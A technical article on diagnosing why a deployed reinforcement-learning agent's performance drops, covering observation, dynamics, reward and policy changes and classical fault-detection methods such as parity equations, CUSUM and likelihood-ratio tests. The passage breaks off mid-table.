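# Diagnosing the cause of degraded behaviour in deployed learning agents

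## What can change between a trained agent and its world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score over time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually stored in a neural network, that turns the agent's sensor readings into actions. Engineers then deploy the policy in a vehicle, warehouse or building, where conditions change after training. Sensors drift, motors wear, and the system's owners may change what they want from it. When performance drops, someone has to work out which of these changes caused it, because each needs a very different repair.

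Control engineers began to tackle this problem for ordinary machines in the early 1970s, by comparing measurements with equations that describe the healthy machine. Statisticians separately worked out how to describe changes in the data that reach a predictive model. Diagnosis for reinforcement-learning agents is much younger. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) still presents it as a new research direction.

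### The loop and its return

At each time step the world is in a state *s*. For a delivery robot the state includes where the robot stands, how heavy its load is and which aisles are clear. The agent does not receive the state itself. It receives an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and chooses an action *a*. The world then moves to a next state *s′*, and a reward *r* scores the step. The usual reference for the formal version of this loop, the partially observable Markov decision process, is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. Four functions describe the loop:

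- O(o | s), the observation function, gives the probability of each observation in a given state.
- π(a | o), the policy, gives the probability that the agent picks each action after a given observation.
- P(s′ | s, a), the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state.
- R(s, a), the reward function, gives the score for taking an action in a state.

Many policies also use earlier observations and actions, since a single observation can leave much of the state hidden. This complicates the notation but does not change the argument.

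The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount γ is typically a little below 1. Engineers normally watch the average return over many runs. To see what that average depends on, take the probability of one particular run:

μ(s₀) · O(o₀ | s₀) · π(a₀ | o₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · O(o₁ | s₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

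Here μ is fixed and gives the probability of each starting state. The average return is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's probability times its return, and R supplies the rewards in that return. A change in any of the four functions can lower the average return, and the size of the drop is not enough to identify which one changed.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same division in a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, with separate modules that disturb the observation, the action and the environment. A disturbed action is one where the policy picks *a* but, for example, a faulty motor carries out D(a). For diagnosis, it is simpler to count the motor as part of the dynamics. Anyone who records only the commanded action will see transitions that now follow P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, D(a)), so a worn motor and a slippery floor both count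 as changes to P.

### One loss of return, four repairs

Suppose a trained policy heats a room. It raises the heater's power while the thermometer reads below 20 °C and lowers it while the reading is above. It is freezing outside, 0 °C exactly, and every 100 watts of heat keeps the room one degree warmer than outdoors. The heater can draw at most 2,000 watts. Each hour earns 10 points, minus one point for every degree between the room's true temperature and the temperature the owner wants. Once the temperature has settled, the healthy system and four altered ones look like this:

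| What changed | True temperature | Thermometer reading | Commanded power | Points per hour | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 °C | 20 °C | 2,000 W | 10 | None |
| Thermometer reads 2 °C too high | 18 °C | 20 °C | 1,800 W | 8 | Recalibrate the thermometer |
| Heater delivers 90% of the commanded power | 18 °C | 18 °C | 2,000 W | 8 | Mend the heater |
| Owner now wants 18 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 2,000 W | 8 | Give the policy the new target |
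| Software update installs a policy trained for 18 °C | 18 °C | 18 °C | 1,800 W | 8 | Restore the old policy |

The thermometer is an observation change (O), the heater is a dynamics change (P), and the owner's new wish is a reward change (R). The software update is an agent-side change (π) because the program changed while the house and the owner stayed the same. Each of the four lowers the score by exactly two points an hour.

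A wrong diagnosis can waste money and also create a new fault. An engineer who blames the policy when the thermometer is biased could retrain it until the score recovers, but the new policy would aim for a reading of 22 °C. Once somebody replaced the thermometer, that policy would overheat the room on a mild day.

Blaming the policy seems to be the common mistake. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) describe a warehouse robot that repeatedly fails to deliver its packages. Its policy may be flawed, or a new pallet may block every route, in which case retraining will not help. They write that people often attribute such failures to the agent by reflex. They propose giving the same task, in a simulator, to an independent planning program. If the planner finds a safe route and the agent does not,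 the error is the agent's. Agent error in this sense is broader than agent-side change, because it includes flaws the policy has had since training. Such a flaw can stay hidden for months until something in the world exposes it, so a policy can be at fault without having changed.

### Detection, isolation and identification

*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), distinguishes three tasks. Detection establishes that a fault is present and when, isolation establishes its kind and location, and identification establishes its size and how it varies over time. In the heated room, noticing 8 points where there used to be 10 is detection, naming the thermometer is isolation, and finding that it reads two degrees high is identification. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) instead uses "estimation" for reconstructing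 a fault's size and "identification" for classifying the fault.

Detection is a yes-or-no decision, and *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes isolation as significantly more difficult. A method can be good at detecting faults without helping to isolate them. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for instance, uses past rewards from a trained agent that no longer changes to test whether its rewards are lower in a new environment. All four altered rooms would set off the same alarm. Isermann, in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, makes a similar complaint about industrial plants. Operators traditionally checked whether single measurements stayed within limits or followed a trend, which usually did not let them diagnose faults, so engineers turned to models of the process.

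A model makes it possible to compute a residual, a quantity calculated from measured signals that stays near zero while the system behaves as the model predicts. For the heated room, the residual can be the thermometer reading minus the outdoor temperature, minus one degree for every 100 watts of commanded power. In the healthy room this is 20 − 0 − 20 = 0. The biased thermometer gives 20 − 0 − 18 = +2, and the worn heater gives 18 − 0 − 20 = −2. The sign of the residual therefore separates the two causes, which the score could not do. Subtracting a prediction from a measurement is the simplest case. As *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data* (2021) points out, any relation that follows from redundancy among the signals will work, and software can extract such relations from records of normal operation when nobody has written down the equations.

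New insulation would also produce a residual of +2, because the room would then need less power to reach 20 °C, even though nothing is broken. Engineers therefore prefer sets of residuals, each sensitive to some faults but not others. The software update leaves this residual at zero, since the equation describes the house and has no term for the policy. Engineers can detect the update by running a saved copy of the old policy on the same readings and comparing the commands. At a reading of 18 °C, the old policy would have demanded full power, but the logged value was 1,800 watts.

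The owner's new wish passes both checks. It hardly counts as a fault in the classical vocabulary, because IFAC defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable condition. In this room, the owner has changed what counts as acceptable while every property has stayed the same.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians classify changes differently, starting from a model that predicts an outcome from inputs. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change, but the outcome depends on them as before. Under concept shift, the same input now goes with a different outcome. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction, which they call virtual and real drift, and apply it to a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object. If a new kind of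 object appears, the drift is virtual, and what the robot has learned about the old object still holds. If touching the old object now brings a punishment, the drift is real.

These categories don't line up with O, P and R. If the thermometer reading is the input and the hourly score is the outcome, the worn heater causes covariate shift, because it moves the reading from 20 to 18 and a reading of 18 always meant 8 points. The software update produces the same reading and score. The biased thermometer causes concept shift, because the policy drives the reading back to 20, where the input looks normal but the score has dropped from 10 to 8. The owner's new wish also produces a reading of 20 and a score of 8. The statistical categories thus sort the four suspects into two pairs, each with one cause in the machinery of the house and one outside it, and the commanded power is needed to distinguish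 the causes within each pair.

Covariate shift can also expose an existing weakness in the model. Cossu and colleagues describe a "zoom-in" drift, in which the data concentrate in a region that was rare during training and that the model therefore learned only roughly. Performance falls even though neither the model nor the correct answers have changed. They also report that researchers studying data streams have often treated the distinction between the two drifts as of little practical relevance, because both call for updating the model. That is reasonable if updating is the only available remedy, but much less so for a machine with a thermometer that someone could recalibrate.

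### What the engineer gets to see

The policy π can be ruled out as the cause if it is frozen, meaning that its weights have not changed since the end of training, and the software around it is intact. A policy that keeps learning remains a possible cause because its behaviour changes from week to week. Since its actions influence what it observes next, its observations also shift, even if the environment doesn't change. It may also learn to compensate for a worn part, so that the return recovers while the part continues to wear.

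Some recent agents have fixed weights but adapt by reading a record of their own recent experience. Run and Ding (2026) survey them in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. After the world changes, the record mixes valid evidence with stale evidence, and the agent can fail because it received the wrong part of the record. Unchanged weights therefore don't rule out the agent as the cause of the failure. Run and Ding also warn against judging agents by average return, since an agent that recovers immediately after every change can have a similar average to one that fails catastrophically after each change but does well in between.

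Whether anyone records the reward matters just as much. During training, a program computes it at every step. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) observe that scoring in deployment often requires human supervision or expensive monitoring equipment, and they treat the absence of rewards as the realistic assumption. The formula given earlier for the probability of a run does not contain R, so if a frozen policy does not take the reward as an input and nobody logs it, a reward change leaves the statistics of the whole record unchanged. If the reward is logged, its readings may be wrong. Gu and colleagues distinguish a corrupted reading of the reward from a changed reward function, and a fall in the logged reward is consistent with either.

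Even a correct log can be slow to show a problem. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) disturbed 21 trained agents, all controlling the same simulated two-legged runner, in 168 trials. An alarm on the reward caught 44.0% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 184 observation windows. A second alarm monitored how well observations and actions predicted what came next, along with three related quantities. It caught 89.3%, with a median delay of 42 windows. The comparison somewhat favours the second alarm, because a deviation in any of its four quantities counted as a detection, while the reward alarm monitored only one. The authors also work for the company that developed the measure, and they leave automatically identifying the cause of a disturbance for future work. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a disturbance can affect a frozen policy well before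 the reward shows it.

### Where evidence can come from

Research has studied some of these changes more than others. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed describing every change in an environment by the part of the decision process it alters. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, later sorted eleven earlier works on changing environments this way. Four let only the dynamics change, three only the reward, and four both, while none let the observation function change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also found that changes in observation were studied less often. Those works are mostly about adapting to a change. Work on detecting anomalies can focus on observation instead. Müller and colleagues describe one study whose four test anomalies all affected observations: noise, a sensor shutdown, a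 calibration failure and sensor drift.

Different kinds of evidence also support different conclusions. A proof can establish that two causes must leave different traces, or that they cannot, but only for systems that satisfy its equations. Tests on industrial machines show whether the traces are still detectable in real noise, usually with a modest number of well-understood sensors. In a simulator, the experimenter injects the fault and so knows the right answer, but only for the faults they chose to try. Camera images and other observations with thousands of dimensions need separate tests, because a learned model has to replace the written equations, and its errors can look like faults.

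Passive records can still miss some damage. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers a robot with a weakened joint that its current task hardly uses. The robot's observations can be indistinguishable from those of a healthy robot, and its return does not fall until a later task needs the joint. Finding such damage early requires making the robot move the joint on purpose. Experiments that intervene on an agent can therefore settle questions that observation leaves open. Incident reports, by contrast, describe real failures in systems that people depended on, but investigators had to reconstruct the cause afterwards, usually without a second run in which only the suspected part was different.

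## Theory: how residuals single out a faulty part

In the heated room, one equation was enough to tell a biased thermometer from a worn heater. An aircraft has many more parts that can fail, so its engineers need a systematic way to find equations that different faults violate. Much of the theory comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Beard (1970), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, studied how a control system could restructure itself after losing sensors or actuators. Alan Willsky, also at MIT, reviewed the early methods in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975). Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divided the problem into computing residuals and deciding from them what has failed. The first step is mostly algebra, but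 the second is harder because real signals are noisy.

### Analytical redundancy

The obvious way to check a sensor is to mount identical ones next to it. With three sensors in total, a majority vote can identify a faulty one. In *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, Chow (1980) calls this direct redundancy because it relates readings taken at the same instant. The sensors need not be identical. The readings from four accelerometers mounted at different angles in three-dimensional space must satisfy a linear equation, so three of the readings can predict the fourth.

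Voting needs a lot of duplicate hardware, though, and comparing sensors with one another cannot reveal a failed actuator. Chow's remedy is temporal redundancy, which relates readings and commands at different times. The example is a moving vehicle with velocity v:

v(k+1) = αv(k) + Tu(k)

Here T is the length of a time step, u is the commanded engine force divided by the vehicle's mass, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for friction and drag. Analytical redundancy covers both direct relations and temporal ones like this. If the velocity sensor works but its readings don't satisfy the equation, the engine is not delivering the force the controller commanded. But a broken velocity sensor could cause the same mismatch, so one relation can show that something is wrong with the sensor or the engine, but it takes several to show which.

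### Cancelling the unknown state

Engineers rarely know the full state of a machine, and without it they cannot predict the readings directly. Parity equations get around this by eliminating the state. Take a linear system

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),  y(t) = Cx(t)

where x lists the numbers that make up the state, u is the command, y lists the sensor readings, and A, B and C are known matrices. Starting s steps before the present, the readings are

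- y(t−s) = Cx(t−s)
- y(t−s+1) = CAx(t−s) + CBu(t−s)
- y(t−s+2) = CA²x(t−s) + CABu(t−s) + CBu(t−s+1)

and so on up to y(t). Every line contains the same unknown, x(t−s). Stacked on top of each other, the lines become

Y = Oₛx(t−s) + HₛU

where Y holds all the readings in the window and U all the commands. Oₛ is the stack C, CA, CA², …, CAˢ, and Hₛ holds the factors in front of the commands.

The trick is to find a nonzero matrix Pₛ with PₛOₛ = 0. Multiplying the stacked equation by Pₛ makes the state drop out, so in a healthy system without noise

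r = Pₛ(Y − HₛU) = 0

whatever the state was and whatever the controller did. Each row of Pₛ gives one parity equation. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, call the set of all possible rows the parity space.

Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, carries faults and noise through the same steps. Let F hold the size of each fault at each moment in the window, let Gₛ describe how the faults reach the readings, and let N collect the noise. The readings are then Y = Oₛx(t−s) + HₛU + GₛF + N, and the residual becomes

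r = Pₛ(GₛF + N)

The state and the commands cancel out, so anything left in the residual r comes from a fault or from noise. The same method can remove a disturbance such as wind, if the engineer knows how it enters the equations. Pₛ then has to cancel the wind as well, which leaves fewer parity equations.

A window of s+1 steps with p sensors contains (s+1)p readings and n unknowns, one for each number in the state. If the readings together determine the state, there are (s+1)p − n independent parity equations. Chow also shows that, given a long enough window, each sensor has a parity equation that involves no other sensor. The sensor can therefore be checked against its own past readings and the commands, as long as the actuators work.

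For a plant with one state variable, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), and one sensor that reads x directly, a window of two steps gives O₁ = (1, 0.9). The row P₁ = (−0.9, 1) cancels it, since −0.9 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 = 0. The residual is y(t) − 0.9y(t−1) − u(t−1), the error in predicting the present reading from the previous reading and input. A plant this small doesn't need the algebra, but it is useful when the state has five or fifty components and no sensor reads most of them.

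### A plant with two sensors and a logged reward

To isolate a fault, engineers need a set of structured residuals, each of which responds to some faults but not others. *Fault detection and diagnosis* describes how to build each residual by treating the faults it should not respond to as disturbances and cancelling them along with the state. The design goal is a table with a row for each residual and a column for each fault, with a 1 where the residual should respond and a 0 where it should not. Each column is the signature of one fault, and engineers diagnose a fault by comparing the pattern of alarms with the columns.

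The plant above can show the whole procedure. Give it a second sensor, so that y₁ and y₂ both read x, and a reward R = −x² − 0.1u², which penalises distance from zero and, more lightly, effort. A separate instrument measures the reward without using either sensor. Five residuals then give this table:

| Residual | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Dynamics | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ = y₁(t) − y₂(t) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
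| r₂ = y₁(t) − 0.9y₁(t−1) − u(t−1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r₃ = y₂(t) − 0.9y₂(t−1) − u(t−1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₄ = R(t) + y₁(t)² + 0.1u(t)² | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r₅ = R(t) + y₂(t)² + 0.1u(t)² | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The columns give the signatures, which are (1,1,0,1,0) for sensor 1, (1,0,1,0,1) for sensor 2, (0,1,1,0,0) for the dynamics and (0,0,0,1,1) for the reward. A change in the dynamics moves x somewhere unexpected, but both sensors still report where it is, so they agree with each other and with the reward. A change in the reward function does not affect the sensors, so only the two reward checks fail.

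The rows r₄ and r₅ extend the classical scheme, because redundancy relations in Chow's definition link sensor outputs and actuator inputs, and a reward is neither. With only the first three rows, the reward column would be (0,0,0), so a new reward function would look the same as no fault, as it did in the heated room. The extension also requires more than linear algebra, because the reward contains the square of the state.

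It works here because the reward counts as a third measurement. For linear systems, *Fault detection and diagnosis* gives a rule of thumb that the number of measurements must exceed the number of disturbances plus the largest number of zeros in any row. The example has three measurements, no disturbances and two zeros in each row, so it just meets this condition. The reward must also be measured independently. If the program computed it from y₁, a biased sensor 1 would corrupt both terms of r₄ equally, and r₄ would stay at zero.

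Actual values show how much the ones in the table conceal. Suppose an operator keeps the command at u = 0.2, so that the state rests at x = 2 and the reward at −4.004. Then one of three things happens:

| Residual | Sensor 1 reads 1 too high | 0.9 in the dynamics falls to 0.8 | −x² in the reward becomes −1.5x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r₂ | 1, then 0.1 | −0.2, shrinking to −0.1 | 0 |
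| r₃ | 0 | −0.2, shrinking to −0.1 | 0 |
| r₄ | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| r₅ | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The sensor bias produces a full-sized r₂ for only one step. After that, the previous reading is also too high, and the two errors nearly cancel, leaving 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Chow describes a more extreme case, in which an accelerometer predicts the change in a velocity reading. The previous velocity then has a weight of 1 instead of 0.9, so a constant bias in the velocity sensor appears in the residual for one step and can't be detected from it afterwards.

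Chow's solution is to predict further ahead, starting from one measured value and running the model forward without using more sensor readings. A later sensor bias then stays in the residual at full size. In the example plant, this also makes the dynamics fault much more visible, because the prediction stays at 2 while the true state falls to 1, giving a residual of −1 instead of −0.1. However, small prediction errors can also build up, so Chow suggests restarting the prediction periodically or correcting it slightly at each step with the latest reading.

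Whether some faults show up in the residuals also depends on the plant's state. At x = 0, neither the new coefficient in the dynamics nor the new weight in the reward would affect the residuals. An agent that maximises this reward steers x towards zero, so the better it performs, the less either change shows up in the residuals. At x = −0.5, a sensor that reads 1 too high reports +0.5. The two values have the same square, so r₄ is zero even though the table has a 1 for this fault.

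The table can also identify some combinations of faults. Each pair of faults sets off a different set of alarms, such as (1,1,1,1,0) for sensor 1 and the dynamics. But any three faults set off all five alarms, and so do the two sensor faults together. To separate any number of simultaneous faults, each fault needs its own residual. *Fault detection and diagnosis* shows that this generally requires at least as many measurements as there are faults and disturbances, and the example has only three measurements for four faults.

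### Errors in the model

All of this assumes that the 0.9 is right. If the true coefficient has been 0.88 since the plant was built, r₂ and r₃ settle at −0.02x, and the pattern is (0,1,1,0,0), the same as for a change in the dynamics. An engineer cannot tell from the table alone whether the plant has changed or the model was never accurate, but could tell with records from the first day. Chow and Lou's team made the general point that a method that amplifies the effects of a failure will also amplify any model error with similar effects.

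Some parity equations are less affected by errors in the model than others. The comparison r₁, for example, does not use the number 0.9, so an error in that number cannot affect it. Chow makes the same point with an aircraft, whose velocity and acceleration are related in two ways. Acceleration is by definition the rate of change of velocity, which holds however uncertain the model of the aircraft is. Velocity also affects acceleration through the aerodynamic forces, but engineers know those forces only from experiments, and not very accurately. A detector should therefore rely mainly on the definition.

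Chow and colleagues list several models that might be true, each with its own Oₛ, and look for rows of Pₛ that come as close as possible to cancelling all the Oₛ matrices. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, gives these rows in order from most to least robust, with a number for how far each falls short of cancelling them. The researchers add that the most robust equation is not always the most useful, since a less robust one may be extremely sensitive to a particular failure. Estimating parity equations from recorded data introduces further errors.

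### Thresholds and small faults

With noise, no residual is exactly zero, so each needs a threshold for how large it must be to count as an alarm. Suppose each sensor in the example has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and nothing else is noisy. Near x = 2, the residuals' standard deviations are about 0.14 for r₁, 0.13 for r₂ and r₃, and 0.4 for r₄ and r₅, because squaring a reading near 2 magnifies its error about fourfold. Thresholds at three standard deviations keep false alarms rare. These are 0.42 for r₁, 0.40 for r₂ and r₃, and 1.2 for r₄ and r₅.

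If sensor 1 reads 0.3 too high, then on average r₁ is 0.3, r₂ is 0.3 for one step and 0.03 afterwards, and r₄ is 1.29. Only r₄ passes its threshold, so the pattern is (0,0,0,1,0), which matches no fault's signature. If the software picks the most similar column, it chooses the reward, whose column differs in one place, over sensor 1, whose column differs in two. The engineer then asks what the owner has changed about the task, when in fact the sensor needs recalibrating.

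Gertler and Singer, two control engineers, analysed this kind of error in 1990. A fault of marginal size trips some of its residuals and not others, so its signature loses some of its ones. A table is weakly isolating if all its columns are different and none is all zeros. It is strongly isolating if, in addition, no column can turn into another by losing ones. (*Fault detection and diagnosis* uses "strongly isolable" for the separation of simultaneous faults, which is a different property.)

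The five-residual table is strongly isolating. With only r₁ and r₂, the signatures are (1,1) for sensor 1, (1,0) for sensor 2 and (0,1) for the dynamics. These all differ, which is enough for weak isolation. But when sensor 1 reads 1 too high, r₂ drops to 0.1 after the first step, which is below its threshold, while r₁ stays above its own. The pattern becomes (1,0), which exactly matches the signature of sensor 2, so the diagnosis is a fault in the healthy sensor. Adding r₃ prevents this error because the signature of sensor 2 becomes (1,0,1), which a fault in sensor 1 cannot produce.

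Strong isolation only helps if the software can answer "unknown". It guarantees that a weakened signature never equals another fault's complete signature, so a rule that requires an exact match will report "unknown" for the bias of 0.3. A rule that always picks the closest column can still pick the wrong fault. Accepting the "unknown" seems wise, at least until more data arrive.

### Collecting evidence over time

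The fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in the dynamics produces residuals of −0.2 at most, which are below the threshold of 0.40 and would usually go unnoticed. A single value is weak evidence, but the same small deviation at every step is not. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds the deviations up. For an upward shift it computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − κ)

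and gives an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance κ is usually about half the smallest shift worth detecting. In a healthy system, r averages zero, so subtracting κ keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. After a shift larger than κ, the sum climbs.

The dynamics fault shifts r₂ and r₃ downwards, so the test uses −r in place of r to catch it. With κ = 0.05 and h = 1, and ignoring noise, the first steps add 0.15, 0.13 and 0.114, and the sum passes 1 at the eleventh step. Separate sums for r₂ and r₃ then give the full signature of a change in the dynamics, which the simple thresholds had missed entirely. Raising h would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

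CUSUM tests on separate residuals still have a weakness in isolating faults. The sums rise at different speeds, so the pattern is incomplete for a while and can be misleading. The lasting effect of the 0.3 bias on r₂ is only 0.03, below the allowance of 0.05, so the sum for r₂ would not rise after the first step.

The generalised likelihood ratio test uses the size and timing of the deviations as well as their presence. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) starts with a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that estimates a system's state from noisy readings and predicts the next reading. The filter assumes the system is healthy, and its prediction errors γ serve as residuals. When the system is healthy, these errors are pure noise with a known variance V. A fault of size ν that starts at time θ adds νρ(k,θ) to the error at time k. The trace ρ is what a fault of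 size 1 would add, and it can be calculated in advance for each type of fault.

For each type of fault and each possible starting time, the program computes two sums over the steps j from θ to the present, written here for a single residual:

- d = Σ ρ(j,θ)γ(j)/V, which measures how well the errors match the expected trace
- a = Σ ρ(j,θ)²/V, which measures how much evidence such a fault could have left by now

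The score of the hypothesis is d²/a, and the best estimate of the fault's size is d/a. The program picks the fault type and starting time with the highest score and reports a fault if that score passes a threshold. This one calculation handles detection, isolation and identification. Since the number of possible starting times grows with every step, Willsky restricts the search to a recent window, which has to be long enough to contain sufficient evidence but short enough for a fast response.

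In the example plant, a bias of 1 in sensor 1 leaves the trace 1, 0.1, 0.1, … in r₂, while an actuator that always adds 1 to the command leaves 1, 1, 1, …. The program could therefore tell the two faults apart from r₂ alone if it was recording when the fault began. If it started recording one step later, a sensor bias of 1 and an actuator offset of 0.1 would look the same, which is one reason a plant with only one sensor is so hard to diagnose. Willsky suggests measuring how easily two faults can be confused by correlating their expected traces. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, Bueno, Chow and colleagues use a related measure, the probability of "cross detection", which is the chance that a detector built for one type of failure reacts to another.

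The test assumes that a fault adds a fixed trace to the errors. A changed coefficient instead has an effect that depends on the state, like the −0.1x in the example. In Willsky's experience, detectors designed for added offsets still often detect such changes, and one aircraft design did extremely well at finding sensors whose gain had changed. But the estimated size of the "offset" is then meaningless, so the method may isolate the fault without identifying it.

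When changed coefficients are the main concern, Willsky's alternative is a bank of filters. One Kalman filter is designed for a healthy plant, another for a coefficient of 0.8, another for a biased sensor, and so on. All of them receive the same data, and Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the filters that predict best. Banks of observers, which are state estimators similar to Kalman filters, work in much the same way. A bank can represent almost any fault that someone has thought of, but it needs a filter for each fault and, in principle, for each time the fault could start. Willsky also reports that after a long healthy period, the probability of a fault can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, after which it can never rise again. Setting a minimum probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 solved this.

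### Directions in place of ones and zeros

Several residuals form a vector, and each fault pushes this vector in its own direction. An engineer can therefore isolate a fault by finding which fault's direction is closest to the vector's, without applying a threshold to each residual. Beard's work led to filters that keep the residual pointing in one fixed direction for each fault. *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Chen, 1995) later combined such directional residuals with observers that disturbances do not affect, and used residuals from such observers to diagnose faults in a jet engine model.

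Gustafsson uses a small electric motor to show why directions help with noise. The state is the motor's angle and speed, and sensors measure both every 0.4 seconds. Either the input voltage or the speed sensor can develop an offset. Gustafsson first builds two structured residuals, each meant to respond to only one of the faults. In a simulation without noise, they identify both faults correctly. But they are extremely sensitive to measurement noise, even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 221, which is quite a clean signal.

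The remedy is to rescale the residuals so that the noise is equally strong in every direction. An alarm sounds when the vector of rescaled residuals is longer than a threshold h. With two residuals, the false-alarm rate is exp(−h²/2), so a 5% rate requires h = 2.45. The diagnosis is the fault whose direction makes the smallest angle with the vector. Suppose there are two possible faults, their directions are separated by an angle φ, and the actual fault shifts the vector by a distance m. The chance of naming the wrong fault is then the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds m sin(φ/2). Confusion is therefore likely when a fault is small compared with the noise, or when two faults shift the vector in nearly the same direction.

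For the motor, with a window of two readings, this chance is 0.5%. With a cheaper speed sensor that has ten times the noise variance, it rises to 5%. Adding a third reading to the window makes mistakes very rare but delays the diagnosis slightly. The 0.5% does not depend on which parity equations Gustafsson starts from, so the structured residuals contained the necessary information, but judging each one separately wasted it. These percentages come from a formula that assumes an exact model, noise of known strength with a bell-shaped distribution, and a fault that stays constant over the window, so mistakes would probably be more common on a real motor.

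Gustafsson's larger example simulates an F-16 fighter's vertical motion, with three sensors, five state variables and six possible faults, one for each sensor and each of three actuators. A window of three readings gives 3 × 3 − 5 = 4 residuals. That is too few to give each fault its own residual, but if only one fault occurs at a time, the six can still be told apart by the direction in which they push the residuals. Most of the faults were easy to distinguish. The exceptions were an offset in the forward-acceleration actuator and one in the forward-speed sensor, which push the residuals in almost the same direction. The formula gives a 40% chance of mistaking either for the other. In the simulation, the actuator fault was always identified correctly and the sensor fault 72% of the time. In the terms used for agents, these two faults are a dynamics change and an observation change.

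The sixth fault, an offset in the altitude sensor, had no effect on the residual. In this model the aircraft behaves the same way at every height, and no other instrument measures height, so a sensor that reads 100 metres too high produces exactly the same data as an aircraft flying 100 metres higher. Pₛ cancels the state, which includes height, so it also cancels any fault that has the same effect on the data as a change of state. A longer window or less noise would not make such a fault detectable.

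## Theory: causes that the data cannot tell apart

In Gustafsson's F-16 model, no residual could reveal a biased altitude sensor, because an aircraft flying slightly higher would produce the same readings. The same problem arises in trained agents, with more important pairs of causes. A change in observation can produce exactly the same data as a change in dynamics, and a change in reward can leave the data unchanged. Collecting more of the same data doesn't distinguish these causes, so engineers need to know about such cases when they decide what to log.

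### When a fault is detectable and isolable

The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* gives exact conditions for linear systems without noise. Write the readings as

y = Gu + Ed + Ff

where u holds the commands, d the unknown disturbances and f the faults, each of which may vary over time in any way. G, E and F are matrices of transfer functions, which describe how the whole history of a signal affects the readings. The rank of such a matrix is the number of independent columns, meaning columns that nobody could reproduce by filtering the others over time and adding them up. With m possible faults, and Fⱼ as the column for fault j, the conditions are:

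- Fault j is detectable exactly when rank [E Fⱼ] > rank E, so that no disturbance can imitate it.
- A residual can respond to fault j and ignore a chosen group of other faults exactly when rank [E F₀ Fⱼ] > rank [E F₀], where F₀ holds the columns of the ignored faults.
- Engineers can isolate all m faults, even when several occur together, exactly when rank [E F] = rank E + m.

The guide also defines strong detectability, which requires a lasting fault to leave a lasting residual. A constant bias in Chow's velocity sensor shows up for a single step, so it is detectable but not strongly detectable.

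These matrices have one row per sensor, and a matrix's rank can't exceed its number of rows. This is why, as stated earlier, separating simultaneous faults takes at least as many measurements as faults. Learning the residuals from data does not relax this limit. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (Naderi and Khorasani, 2016) builds filters directly from recorded inputs and outputs, without written equations, but it assumes that the faults are isolable.

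### One sensor, two explanations

In the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), a single sensor reads x. A sensor error f₁ adds directly to the reading, so its column in the matrix from faults to reading is 1. An offset f₂ in the dynamics reaches the sensor through the plant, so its column is 1/(z − 0.9), where z is a shift of one step forward in time. Each fault is detectable on its own. But the matrix [1, 1/(z − 0.9)] has only one row, so its rank is 1, and isolating the two faults requires rank 2. Therefore, no residual can respond to one fault and ignore the other.

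The plant is simple enough to show how one fault imitates the other. For any sensor error f₁, the dynamics offset

f₂(t) = f₁(t+1) − 0.9f₁(t)

produces exactly the same readings. A sudden sensor bias of 1.0, for example, matches a single push of 1.0 followed by a steady 0.1. As in the likelihood ratio example, only that first step separates the bias from a constant offset of 0.1. If the sensor drifts instead, there is no push to look for. These are the errors in predicting each reading from the one before:

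| What happens | First step | Second step | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor jumps by 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
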